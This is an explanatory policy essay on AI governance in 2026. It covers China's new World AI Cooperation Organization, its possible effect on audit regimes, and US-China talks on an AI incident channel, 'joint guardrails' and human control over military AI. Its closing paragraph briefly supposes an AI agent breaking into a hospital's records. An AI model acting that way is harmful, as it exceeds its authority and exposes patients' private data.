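China has created an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city. The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

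KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to developing countries' demands. The year before, he had said that it could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. It therefore has some potential as a standard-setter, and as an intergovernmental organisation it should last longer than a declaration. But experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African countries had joined, and they saw few clear commitments in it.

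WAICO might still complicate an audit regime. If it issued its own certificates on easier terms, a state that failed another body's audit could cite its WAICO certificate instead. The founders of a stricter body could try to agree with China to recognise each other's audits, which would require both sides to publish how they reach their verdicts.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, have so far agreed mainly to talk. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also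 said the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up", but even a friendly audit would require more openness than that.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its rules on remote access to AI chips. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

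Trump went further the next day, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, KJZZ reports. Still, the announcement was a notable change for a president who had rejected most regulation. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, both governments might accept a few shared prohibitions much sooner than inspections.

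The incident channel could lead to better domestic oversight even if the guardrails fail. A government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and the United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records, Washington might learn of it from the company, from a state regulator or from Beijing.
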